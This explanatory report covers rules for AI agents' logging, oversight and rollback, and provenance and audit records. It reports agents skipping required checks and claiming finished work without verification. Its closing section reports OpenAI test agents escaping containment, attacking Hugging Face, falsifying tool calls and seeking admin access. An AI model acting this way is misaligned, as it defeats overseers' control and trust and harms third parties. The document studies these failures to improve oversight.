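The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or people use the systems' output there. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but its duties on logging and oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

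An agent that screens job applicants is therefore likely to be covered. Repairing a test environment for car rental software does not make an agent high-risk, although the agent can do serious damage. General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their intended use is broad. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that makes an agent high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties.

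Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident, and Article 12 does not require them to show who authorised each action. Six months may be too short for an agent with a long memory, because an error stored in that memory may cause harm only after the log showing how the error got there has been deleted.

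Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to implement. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike IMDA's guidance, Article 26 does not list actions that need approval.

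**Reversal.** None of these articles creates a duty to reverse what an agent has done. Article 14 comes closest, requiring that an overseer be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The Act counts decisions as outputs, so an overseer must be able to reverse an agent's refusal of a loan, for example. But Article 14 does not require anyone to repair a decision's consequences, such as by restoring a database the agent has already deleted.

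Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, which providers may achieve through measures such as backup or fail-safe plans. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies and companies that assess creditworthiness, to plan how they will respond if the system harms people's fundamental rights, including how they will handle complaints. Neither article requires an organisation to be able to undo an agent's actions, though either could lead it to prepare for repairs. Contract law may still oblige a company to compensate its customers.

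The high-risk duties are also not in force yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that delayed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The deadline for systems in the eight listed areas moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for systems embedded in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, as the law firm Garrigues explains in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. One reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

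### Whether the Act suits agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the Act's approach to oversight fits agents badly. Agents can work faster than people can follow, especially when several of them interact or create further agents, and people only partly understand how agents reach decisions. Close supervision is also expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent, which is that it can work by itself.

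The paper questions whether two familiar safeguards will solve this. One is an emergency switch that shuts a system down after certain events. It works only if someone has specified those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Rules written in advance would probably not have mentioned fish. However, a trigger does not have to describe the exact mistake. A spending limit could have reduced the losses without anyone foreseeing what Claude would buy.

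The manual stop button that Article 14 mentions works only if someone presses it in time, though it needs no predefined trigger. Crane was watching his screen and had nine seconds to react. A gate that blocks deletions until someone approves them would have been more useful.

Rollback has a different weakness, because it needs a known safe state to return to. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that there may be none once an agent has taken irreversible actions. They are right about a confidential email that has already reached a stranger, but this is less of a problem for a database with a recent snapshot or a payment that the recipient can refund. The argument therefore supports basing an agent's permissions on whether its actions can be repaired, but not abandoning rollback where it works.

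They also argue that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures, but Article 26 does not clearly require deployers to implement them. The deployer's general duty to follow instructions may not extend to setting up a complex oversight system. How much this matters depends on the instructions. If a provider writes that the agent must not make payments without approval, a deployer that removes the approval point is plainly not following them. If the provider only recommends "appropriate human supervision", the deployer can comply with very little supervision.

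### Standards work in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US body that writes widely used voluntary standards, had several projects on AI agents under way by July 2026 but no finished agent standard. It had launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The project closest to the provenance requirement was at NIST's cyber security centre, which was working on how existing methods of identification and authorisation could apply to agents. NIST also planned reports adapting its security controls to AI systems, including multi-agent systems.

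NIST also asked companies for evidence on agent security. Microsoft replied that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Anthropic and Perplexity warned that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. A future standard may therefore call for fewer but more carefully chosen approvals. Until NIST finishes this work, US deployers can use its general 2023 AI risk framework, which was not written for agents.

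### How specific each text is

| Text and legal force | Provenance | Human oversight | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, voluntary | Specific on identity, delegated authority and protected logs | Specific on four situations that call for approval | Vague: reversibility is a risk factor, and fallback is something to consider |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, voluntary | Specific on tool use, sources and chains of authority | Specific on who sets approval points and on examples | Vague: a stated priority, with practical advice only on restoring the agent or reducing its autonomy |
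| Ten principles from the Singapore meeting, voluntary | Specific on identity and reconstructing actions | Specific on forms of oversight, vague on when to relax approval | Specific on who reverts effects, vague on how and how fast |
| EU AI Act, binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Specific on automatic logs and retention; no explicit duty to record authority | Specific on the power to intervene, vague on what deployers must set up | Absent as a duty; an overseer must be able to reverse an output |
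| NIST's work on agents, voluntary and unfinished | In preparation, with work on identity and authorisation | No finished agent standard | No finished agent standard |

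## What a record of an agent's run must contain

Under the official texts, organisations should keep records that let people reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. Most software already keeps a log of events in the order they happened. A log can show that an agent read a policy and then made a payment, but not whether the policy justified or influenced the payment. To show that, a record must also contain the relations between events.

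### Artifacts and occurrences

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues define execution provenance as a typed graph. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by lines, or edges, and "typed" means that every node and edge has a label for its kind. In their notation:

G = (V, E, τ, λ, α)

V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. The function τ gives each node its type, λ gives each edge its relation, and α attaches details such as times and content.

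An artifact is a node with content that someone can compare with other content, such as a document, a tool output, a message or a value passed to a tool. An occurrence is an event with an actor, a start time and an end time, such as a tool call or a memory read. The graph also has nodes for the actors, which are people, models and tools.

Suppose a customer emails a shop on 20 May to say that an €80 kettle arrived broken. The shop's agent searches for the refund policy, which allows refunds for damage reported within 30 days of delivery. The agent looks up the order, finds that the kettle arrived on 12 May, concludes that the customer qualifies and calls the payment tool.

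A log might record the order lookup as one entry containing both the request and the reply. The graph splits this entry into an occurrence (the lookup) and an artifact (the order record it returned). An investigator can then check separately whether the lookup took place and whether the order record was right.

### Nine relations

Wang and colleagues define nine relations, all of which could appear in the record of this refund.

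| Relation | When it holds | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Support | One artifact, taken as true, gives good enough grounds for a claim or for the condition an action must meet | The policy and the delivery date support the refund |
| Contradict | Two artifacts cannot both be true of the same time | The email gives the delivery date as 14 May, the order record as 12 May |
| Invalidate | Later information, at least as authoritative, means that nobody should rely on a claim any more | A payment record arrives showing that a colleague had already refunded the order |
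| Derive | One artifact's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | The €80 in the payment request comes from the order record |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The email's arrival starts the run |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an earlier artifact or step | A different price would have led to a different refund |
| Use | The harness supplied an artifact to a step | The harness gave the model the email, policy and order record |
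| Generate | A step produced an artifact | The lookup produced the order record |
| Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | The order's status changes from "delivered" to "refunded" |

The relations fall into four families according to how someone can establish them. Support, contradict and invalidate depend on meaning, so a person or a model has to compare the contents. For example, a policy can support a refund even if the agent never opened the policy. Reviewers need to agree beforehand on how strong the grounds for a relation must be, or they will record different relations from the same documents. For invalidate, they must also decide which source has more authority.

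Derivation describes where content came from, but does not guarantee that the agent conveyed it accurately. If a policy allows 30 days and the agent summarises it as allowing 90, the summary still derives from the policy, but the policy does not support it.

Trigger and depend-on describe causes. The usual test is to remove or change the suspected cause and run the agent again. If the agent pays €80 whatever price the order record contains, the payment did not depend on that price. Use, generate and update describe procedural steps, which the harness can normally record as they happen.

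The record deliberately does not treat order in time as a relation between nodes. Each node has a timestamp, which shows that the agent read the policy before it paid, but this order alone does not show that the policy was a reason for the payment.

### How an edge gets into the record

Edges also differ in origin. An instrumented edge comes directly from the harness or another part of the running system. Use and generate edges are always instrumented, and a trigger edge can be, for instance when the harness starts a run because an email has arrived. An inferred edge comes from someone's later judgement or from a test such as a replay, and depend-on edges are always inferred. A declared edge is the agent's own assertion, and Wang and colleagues treat it as the weakest of the three.

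Suppose the agent writes, "I issued this refund under the damaged-goods policy." The harness can record that the model produced this sentence, but the connection between the policy and the refund is still only a declaration. The PocketOS agent's "confession" was also a declaration, as is any reasoning a model writes before it acts. Such text is another output, not an observation of the computation that led to the action. A model can cite a passage that had no effect on it, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

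Declarations are still useful because reviewers can check them. Wang and colleagues define a citation error as a source that the agent cites for a claim but reviewers do not judge to support it. An attribution gap is a source that supports the claim but is not cited by the agent. To reveal either one, a record must keep the agent's assertion separate from the reviewers' judgement.

Logging every word the model produces, instead of every step, adds detail but cannot establish that one thing depended on another or that a policy supported an action. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the remaining budget on the ability to replay runs and on a consistent procedure for judging whether an action was supported. Replays have to use recorded or simulated tools, because a replay connected to the live payment system would issue a second refund. Models can also give different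 answers to the same input, so a single changed result may be due to chance.

### What a log of the refund would miss

If the kettle had arrived on 2 April, 48 days before the email, the agent might still have read the email, searched for the policy, looked up the order and paid the refund. A log of event names would have the same four entries in the same order. The graph would also have the same use edges, but the policy and the delivery date would no longer support the refund.

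A log that stores full contents would let an investigator work out from the dates whether the policy supported a refund. That may be practical for one disputed refund but not for thousands. A graph with reviewed support edges would let the shop search for every refund that the policy did not support.

The log would not show who authorised the refund either. The customer asked for it but has no authority over the shop's money. The payment tool accepted the agent's credentials, which shows only that the agent had access. The policy sets out which refunds customers can have, but not whether an agent may issue them without approval.

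None of the nine relations records who authorized an action. Wang and colleagues considered an "authorized-by" relation but left it out because the work they reviewed expresses permission only indirectly. They describe the question as open. The case for adding the relation is strong for agents that spend money or delete data. At PocketOS, a record with all nine relations could have traced the token, the request and the deletion without showing that nobody had decided on the deletion.

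In the refund example, the new edge could run from the payment to a rule such as "the support agent may refund up to €100 without approval". The record would also need the rule's version and the name of the manager who issued it. If a gate checked the rule before allowing the payment, the gate could write the edge itself, so nobody would have to rely on the agent's account.

### PROV and OpenTelemetry

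Developers can take some of this from PROV, a general model for describing where things came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published it in 2013. PROV has entities, which correspond to artifacts; activities, which correspond to occurrences; and agents. An agent in PROV is anything with some responsibility for what happened, including a person or an organisation.

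Wang and colleagues keep PROV's use, generate and derive relations unchanged and give four other relations a stricter meaning. For example, PROV can record that an activity used an entity, whereas depend-on adds that the activity would have gone differently without it. The support and contradict relations have no counterpart in PROV, because it describes how things came about and not whether one statement justifies another. PROV's relation for acting on someone's behalf could show that the refund agent worked for the shop's support department, but not that the department allowed this particular refund.

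PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension by Souza and colleagues, adapts the model to AI agents by adding prompts, responses, decisions and tool interactions.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for following a request through several programs. It records each operation as a span, with a start, an end and a link to the operation that called it. The spans of one request form a trace. The refund might have one span for the whole run, with smaller spans inside it for the policy search, the order lookup and the payment. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for describing calls to AI models. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) points out that such traces centre on individual requests, so they do not show which part of a project an agent changed or whether the work is finished.

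The two standards suit different parts of the record. OpenTelemetry can capture what happened during the run, and a program can then convert the spans into a PROV graph. Reviewers add their judgements about support to that graph.

### Records that travel between agents

Suppose the support agent instead asks a payments agent to pay the refund, with the message "Refund order 7310, €80." The payments agent receives an instruction from a trusted agent but no information about the email, the policy or the delivery date. The purchasing scenario in the six-agency guidance has the same weakness.

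A provenance header is a set of fields attached to a message but separate from its text. Web services already use such headers to pass on the identifiers of the trace and the calling span, so that records from different programs can be joined later. Agents need additional fields, and Wang and colleagues list the sender, the receiver, their roles, the content, the evidence cited, the delegated task and whether anyone has verified the message. For a payment, the header should also identify the permission that authorizes it.

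The harness should write the header and copy it onto later messages. If the model does this instead, it may drop or change a field when it summarises the message, and the fields become the model's own declarations. The header also needs to be protected from changes by the programs that pass it on.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for a record that runs from the source data to an action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents.

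Headers only help when agents send messages, and much work passes between sessions through files. Khan and Kumar studied 45 sessions of a coding agent and found 24 pairs in which one session read a file that another had last changed. The median gap between the change and the read was 8.8 days. A rule that linked sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only six of the 24 pairs. Their prototype matched files by location, so a pair shows that the later session used the file, not that its work depended on the contents. Even so, the long gaps are a good reason to record which session wrote each version of a file instead of guessing from session times.

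### Correct answers without the prescribed checks

The result of a run is a poor guide to what the agent did. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four open-weight models in 15,475 trials of simulated business tasks across 13 types of work. The tasks came from SOP-Bench, a benchmark that supplies a written procedure and a set of tools for each one. In half of the design, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other half, a server released one step at a time and waited for the model's report before releasing the next.

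For each trial, Schabert and Peters compared the tools that the model called, C, with those they expected it to call, N:

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

A correct answer counted as "ungrounded" if its coverage was below 0.5. On tasks that involved vetting business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded when the model had the full procedure. For Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four models, 34 of 71 correct answers were ungrounded.

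The paper's introduction describes ungrounded correct answers as those produced without any of the prescribed verification tools. However, the formula also counts runs that called some of the tools but fewer than half. The figures therefore show that the models often skipped most of the checks, though not necessarily all of them. Vetting also had the worst results of any type of work. Across the 12 types included in this measure, ungrounded correct answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of trials.

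Releasing one step at a time reduced this to 0.2–0.3%. On the vetting tasks, DeepSeek V3.2's correct answers fell from 73 to 35 out of 90, but the number backed by enough tool calls fell only from 37 to 35. About half of the original 73 had therefore not come from following the procedure. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the stricter arrangement made the agent much worse.

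The stricter arrangement cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, and its benefit depends partly on how compliance is measured. When Schabert and Peters required runs to call every expected tool instead of half, two of the four models followed the procedure less often under the stricter arrangement. Coverage also ignores the order of the calls, their inputs and whether the model took the results into account. It can show that an identity check took place, but not that the decision depended on it.

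### Text that should not count

An agent's context mixes instructions, records, old memories and text from strangers. A source may be appropriate for deciding one part of an action but not another. In the refund example, the agent can properly use the customer's email to identify the order, but not to decide how much the shop may pay without approval.

Liao, Huang and colleagues built 450 tasks to test whether models respect such differences in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026). Each task had one correct next action and eight pieces of context, and the team examined the choice of tool and two of its inputs separately. They then added a statement that either supported the correct choice or suggested a different one. Each statement had two versions with the same wording, one labelled as coming from a trusted source and the other from an untrusted source.

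Across five open-weight models, changing only a statement's label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases when the statement supported something other than the correct choice, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct choice. These rates measure how much models respond to the label, and some of that response is desirable. When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

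Adding a competing statement labelled untrusted raised the models' error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%. The effect varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's error rate rose from 20.5% to 28.1%, while Qwen3-4B's fell slightly. These tests included an explicit policy about which sources counted. Without it, the error rate with untrusted competing statements was 14.9%, so the written rules reduced the influence of untrusted text but did not eliminate it.

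An input's influence on an agent can stay hidden as long as the agent also has good information. In a baggage task run by Liao and colleagues, the user authorised two bags, but an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the user's authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old preference. A log of the original run would show a correct action and the two pieces of text the model had read. Only the reruns showed that the old preference could determine the model's choice when the authorisation was missing. The researchers found this pattern in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons.

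The team deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting information, so these rates do not measure how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use. The labels were also ordinary text in the prompt. A harness that blocks untrusted values from reaching a payment tool works even if the model ignores the labels.

### Tracing an action back afterwards

A deployer that did not record where an action came from may try to work it out from the log. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces A³Bench, a benchmark that measures how well software can do this. Its 1,396 questions are about actions that agents took in simulated customer service and other work. They cover which policy an action was based on, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure affected it, and what led to unsafe behaviour. A model proposed the answers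 and people checked them.

The team's own method gives the log to three small models. Each compares the agent's action with an alternative that leaves out the part being traced, and measures how strongly each piece of the log affects its preference between the two. The method also favours text related to the question. If the three models identify different sources, another model chooses among their candidates.

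On 1,041 test questions, this method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models they tried. The averages hide large differences between types of question:

| Question | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy was the basis? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
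| How did a failure spread? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to unsafe behaviour? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the method got the origin of a value wrong, it usually picked a later mention of the same value. In one case, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order and used it in two address changes, and the method identified the first address change as the source. An investigator tracing a wrong address would have started with that change instead of the old order.

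Some errors may be reasonable disagreements, because another source was also plausible in the 17.6% of questions that reviewers flagged. Even the right answers are about the visible history, not causes inside the agent. The three small models are not the model that acted, so their preferences cannot establish why it acted.

This kind of reconstruction gets about a third of sources wrong, so it is useful for finding leads but too unreliable to settle who or what was responsible. It is safer to record the origin of important values during the run. Agent-Sentry, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed, does this by tracking which sources contribute to the inputs of sensitive tools.

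### Claims that work is finished

An agent's report that it has finished a task is also a declaration. Khan and Kumar measured how often a coding agent had checked its work before handing it back. They used all 45 session transcripts from one coding tool on Khan's own workstation, from April to October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and found 893 in which the agent changed code. A check could be running a test, running the changed program, or opening the page in a browser.

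Their software found no check after the last change in 224 episodes, or 25.1%. Khan then inspected samples of 30. Of the episodes that the software had labelled unverified, 25 really were, and of those it had labelled verified, one was not. Correcting for both kinds of error gives:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

About 23% of the episodes ended unverified, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The interval reflects uncertainty about the software's labels, not differences between developers, and another person's sessions could give a very different figure. An unverified change may still be correct.

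The result depends on what counts as a check. An early version of the software missed many informal checks and put the share at 42.1%. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the checks the final version found, so a record limited to test reports would have left out most of the agent's checking.

The agent also kept to-do lists. It marked 322 items as completed after changing files, but for 186 of them, no check ran between the change and the mark. Khan and Kumar propose that a record show a task as verified only if a check passed after the last change and covered the files involved. Any later change would return the task to "claimed done".

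They also propose storing the outcome of every request. In their sessions, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file never succeeded, and a record that kept only the requests would show all 40 as changes. The record of the refund likewise needs both the agent's call to the payment tool and the payment provider's confirmation.

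## Making the record trustworthy and usable

When a customer disputes a refund, the log that could settle the matter usually belongs to the shop. Most records of agents have this problem. The deployer or developer whose conduct is in question controls the record, and an agent with enough access may be able to change it too. Wang and colleagues therefore grade records by how well they are protected against later changes:

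- **Logged:** someone has written the record down, and anyone with write access can change it without leaving a sign.
- **Tamper-evident:** a person who checks the record can detect any later alteration.
- **Attested:** someone or something outside the record keeper's control also vouches for the record, such as a service that confirms when it received a fingerprint of it.

### How a hash chain works

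The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. A hash chain applies the function to each record joined to the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the current record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀.

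SHA-256 hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler hash. An agent makes refunds of €80, €95 and €40. Each refund's hash is the remainder when 10 times the previous hash, plus the refund amount, is divided by 97. The chain starts from zero. Later, someone changes the recorded amount of the second refund to €25 to hide an overpayment.

| Record | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recalculated hash |
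|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €80 | 80 | €80 | 80 |
| 2 | €95 | 22 | €25 | 49 |
| 3 | €40 | 66 | €40 | 45 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 49 for the second record, but the log still has 22. If the forger replaces the 22 with 49, the third record's hash is wrong, because it should now be 45 instead of 66. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every hash from the altered record onwards.

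Someone who controls the whole log can do that, and the forged log will then pass the check. The forgery is detectable only if another party has kept the original final hash, 66. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, includes a function that recalculates the chain and reports the first break. Another function supplies the latest hash so that operators can store it where they cannot overwrite it.

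### Signatures and outside storage

A digital signature shows who produced a record and whether it has changed since it was signed. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the harness signs each record and the agent cannot access the secret key, the agent cannot forge an entry in the harness's name. But a deployer that holds the secret key can rewrite the log and sign it again.

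Outside storage addresses this weakness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the operator. It proposes sending hashes to a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain, while the records themselves, many of them sensitive, can stay private. The operator can still rewrite whatever it has added since it last sent a hash, so a daily hash leaves up to a day of records open to change. Similarly, signing an old log protects it from then on but cannot show that nobody changed it earlier.

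### What an intact record cannot prove

Hashes and signatures cannot show that a record is complete or that an entry was true when written. If an agent makes a refund that is never recorded, the hash chain linking the other records remains intact. If the harness records €25 when the payment provider sent €95, the chain preserves the wrong figure. To detect either error, an auditor needs a second record from a system that the action had to pass through.

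In an invented case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. This claim is too vague to check, so the paper narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The narrower claim is that before each of these emails went out, a person approved a permission naming the recipient and the file. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers mail all keep relevant records.

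For one email, all three records agree. For a second, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window and the gateway's log shows a delivery, but the permission server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the agent's log lists no permission, and the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether the email was approved. To support its claim, the firm would need evidence that the gateway captured every such email and that each one had a permission, though the records still could not show what the approver understood.

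### The argument for auditable agents

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability, the goal, means that someone can determine whether an agent followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. Auditing is the examination of that evidence. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

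By their definition, an auditor needs to know what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is sound. One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if a log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't use it to tell whether the agent obeyed a rule that requires them. The log also needs to record context. Unless it includes blocked attempts, an email that a person approved at the first attempt looks the same as one that the agent reworded after a policy check blocked it.

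The paper supports its argument with three sets of results. The first comes from a program that scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them critical, and 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these findings do not measure auditability, but they reason that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. This argument is plausible but indirect.

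The total of 617 is also uncertain as a count of real faults, because only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the program scanned another project, OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings and then classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those reflected deliberate choices about how OpenClaw trusts its extensions, so the false positive rate may be different for the six projects. Still, a raw count from such a scan can greatly overstate the number of real faults.

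A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against the deployer's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. The delay is negligible next to the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond, although the measurement excludes the time a reviewer needs to decide. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These are good results for a small test, and they make overhead a weak excuse for not recording tool calls. However, Aegis records which program made a call more reliably than it records the chain of people and agents behind the call.

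The third paper describes a way for an auditor to work out which agent wrote which passage when the logs are missing. The method hides statistical patterns in each agent's words, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identities, it scored only 22% to 24% on a measure of attribution at the level of whole agents, though other methods scored at most about 4%. The method may give an investigator a lead, but it works only if the deployer has set up the hidden patterns beforehand, and it cannot recover an approval that nobody recorded or show whether a surviving log is genuine.

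Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to accompany an agent. It asks six questions:

1. Which actions does the system record?
2. Which phases of a run does it cover, such as retries and approvals?
3. Which rules can software check from the record?
4. How far back can an auditor trace responsibility?
5. What protects the record from changes?
6. What happens if logs are missing?

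The card would let buyers compare products on points that public documentation often leaves vague. But developers fill it in, so someone still has to check their answers. The paper's evidence also comes entirely from tools that its authors built, and they have not yet fully audited any deployed agent.

### Records for long tasks

Aegis records tool calls, but an agent can go wrong between them. On a long task, the harness periodically summarizes the earlier conversation so that it fits in the model's input. If the summary omits a user's instruction not to contact customers, the agent may later email one, and a log of tool calls will show the email but not why the instruction had no effect.

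Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose creating a record at each of eight points where information moves: when the agent reads something, or when the harness assembles the model's input, shortens the history, writes to long-term memory, merges memories, carries out an action, rolls back or passes work to another agent. Each record contains the time, the previous record's hash, and the information's origin and trust level. It also names the approval behind an action and counts how often the harness has used that approval, because an agent that retries a task may use one approval several times.

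The researchers built a version of this and ran it on 240 multi-step tasks, half of which contained a planted fault. Working backwards from the failure, they identified the step that caused it in 118 of the 120 faulty runs using the full records, compared with 20 using only a log of tool calls and 13 using standard OpenTelemetry traces. When they removed the fields showing where information came from, the success rate with their records fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Most records took between 12 and 22 microseconds to write. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte. Some checks require much more computation, because deciding whether a summary has kept the user's instructions takes another call to a model.

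The 98.3% figure is weak evidence of how often the method would work after a real failure, because the planted faults were of the types the new fields are meant to reveal, and a log of tool calls cannot reveal an instruction that disappeared from a summary. The test does show that these fields contain information that ordinary logs lack. The design also assumes that the operator does not rewrite the log, so it needs outside storage if the operator is under investigation.

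Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that existing logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The finding comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which examined recorded runs from three research benchmarks, not companies' logs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed the runs through software that checked rules such as "an agent may delete something only after someone has approved it". In one benchmark, AgentDojo, no run contained an approval, so the software could not distinguish approved payments from unapproved ones and flagged both. It caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, including 79.2% of those involving banking.

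They also tested rules about where a value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. An attacker could defeat a simple version by planting one line of text that made the value look legitimate. This worked in 94% to 99% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the rule required the value to come from an actual lookup by the agent. A provenance record is therefore useful for such checks only if the harness establishes the value's origin itself instead of accepting a claim in a document.

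### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the records with help from Redwood Research, another research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from a very large but imperfect record.

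Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could often identify which agent wrote a message and which agents read it, which let them reconstruct how the agents divided up work. They also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, but this is less certain than the counts because it depends partly on the agents' own descriptions of their reasons.

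The investigators checked the record's completeness by comparing its two parts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. They estimated that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself. Resets of the agents' environments had erased parts of many transcripts. The comparison resembles the check between the agent and the mail gateway in the email example, except that here OpenAI supplied both records.

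The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate when each action happened, and they checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but a hidden process ran a different command and returned "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would not have caught this, because the entry was already false when the system recorded it. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It also could not rule out that agents had edited the message board. By 19 July, some had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. METR thought significant changes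 were unlikely, because it saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 in computing credit. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

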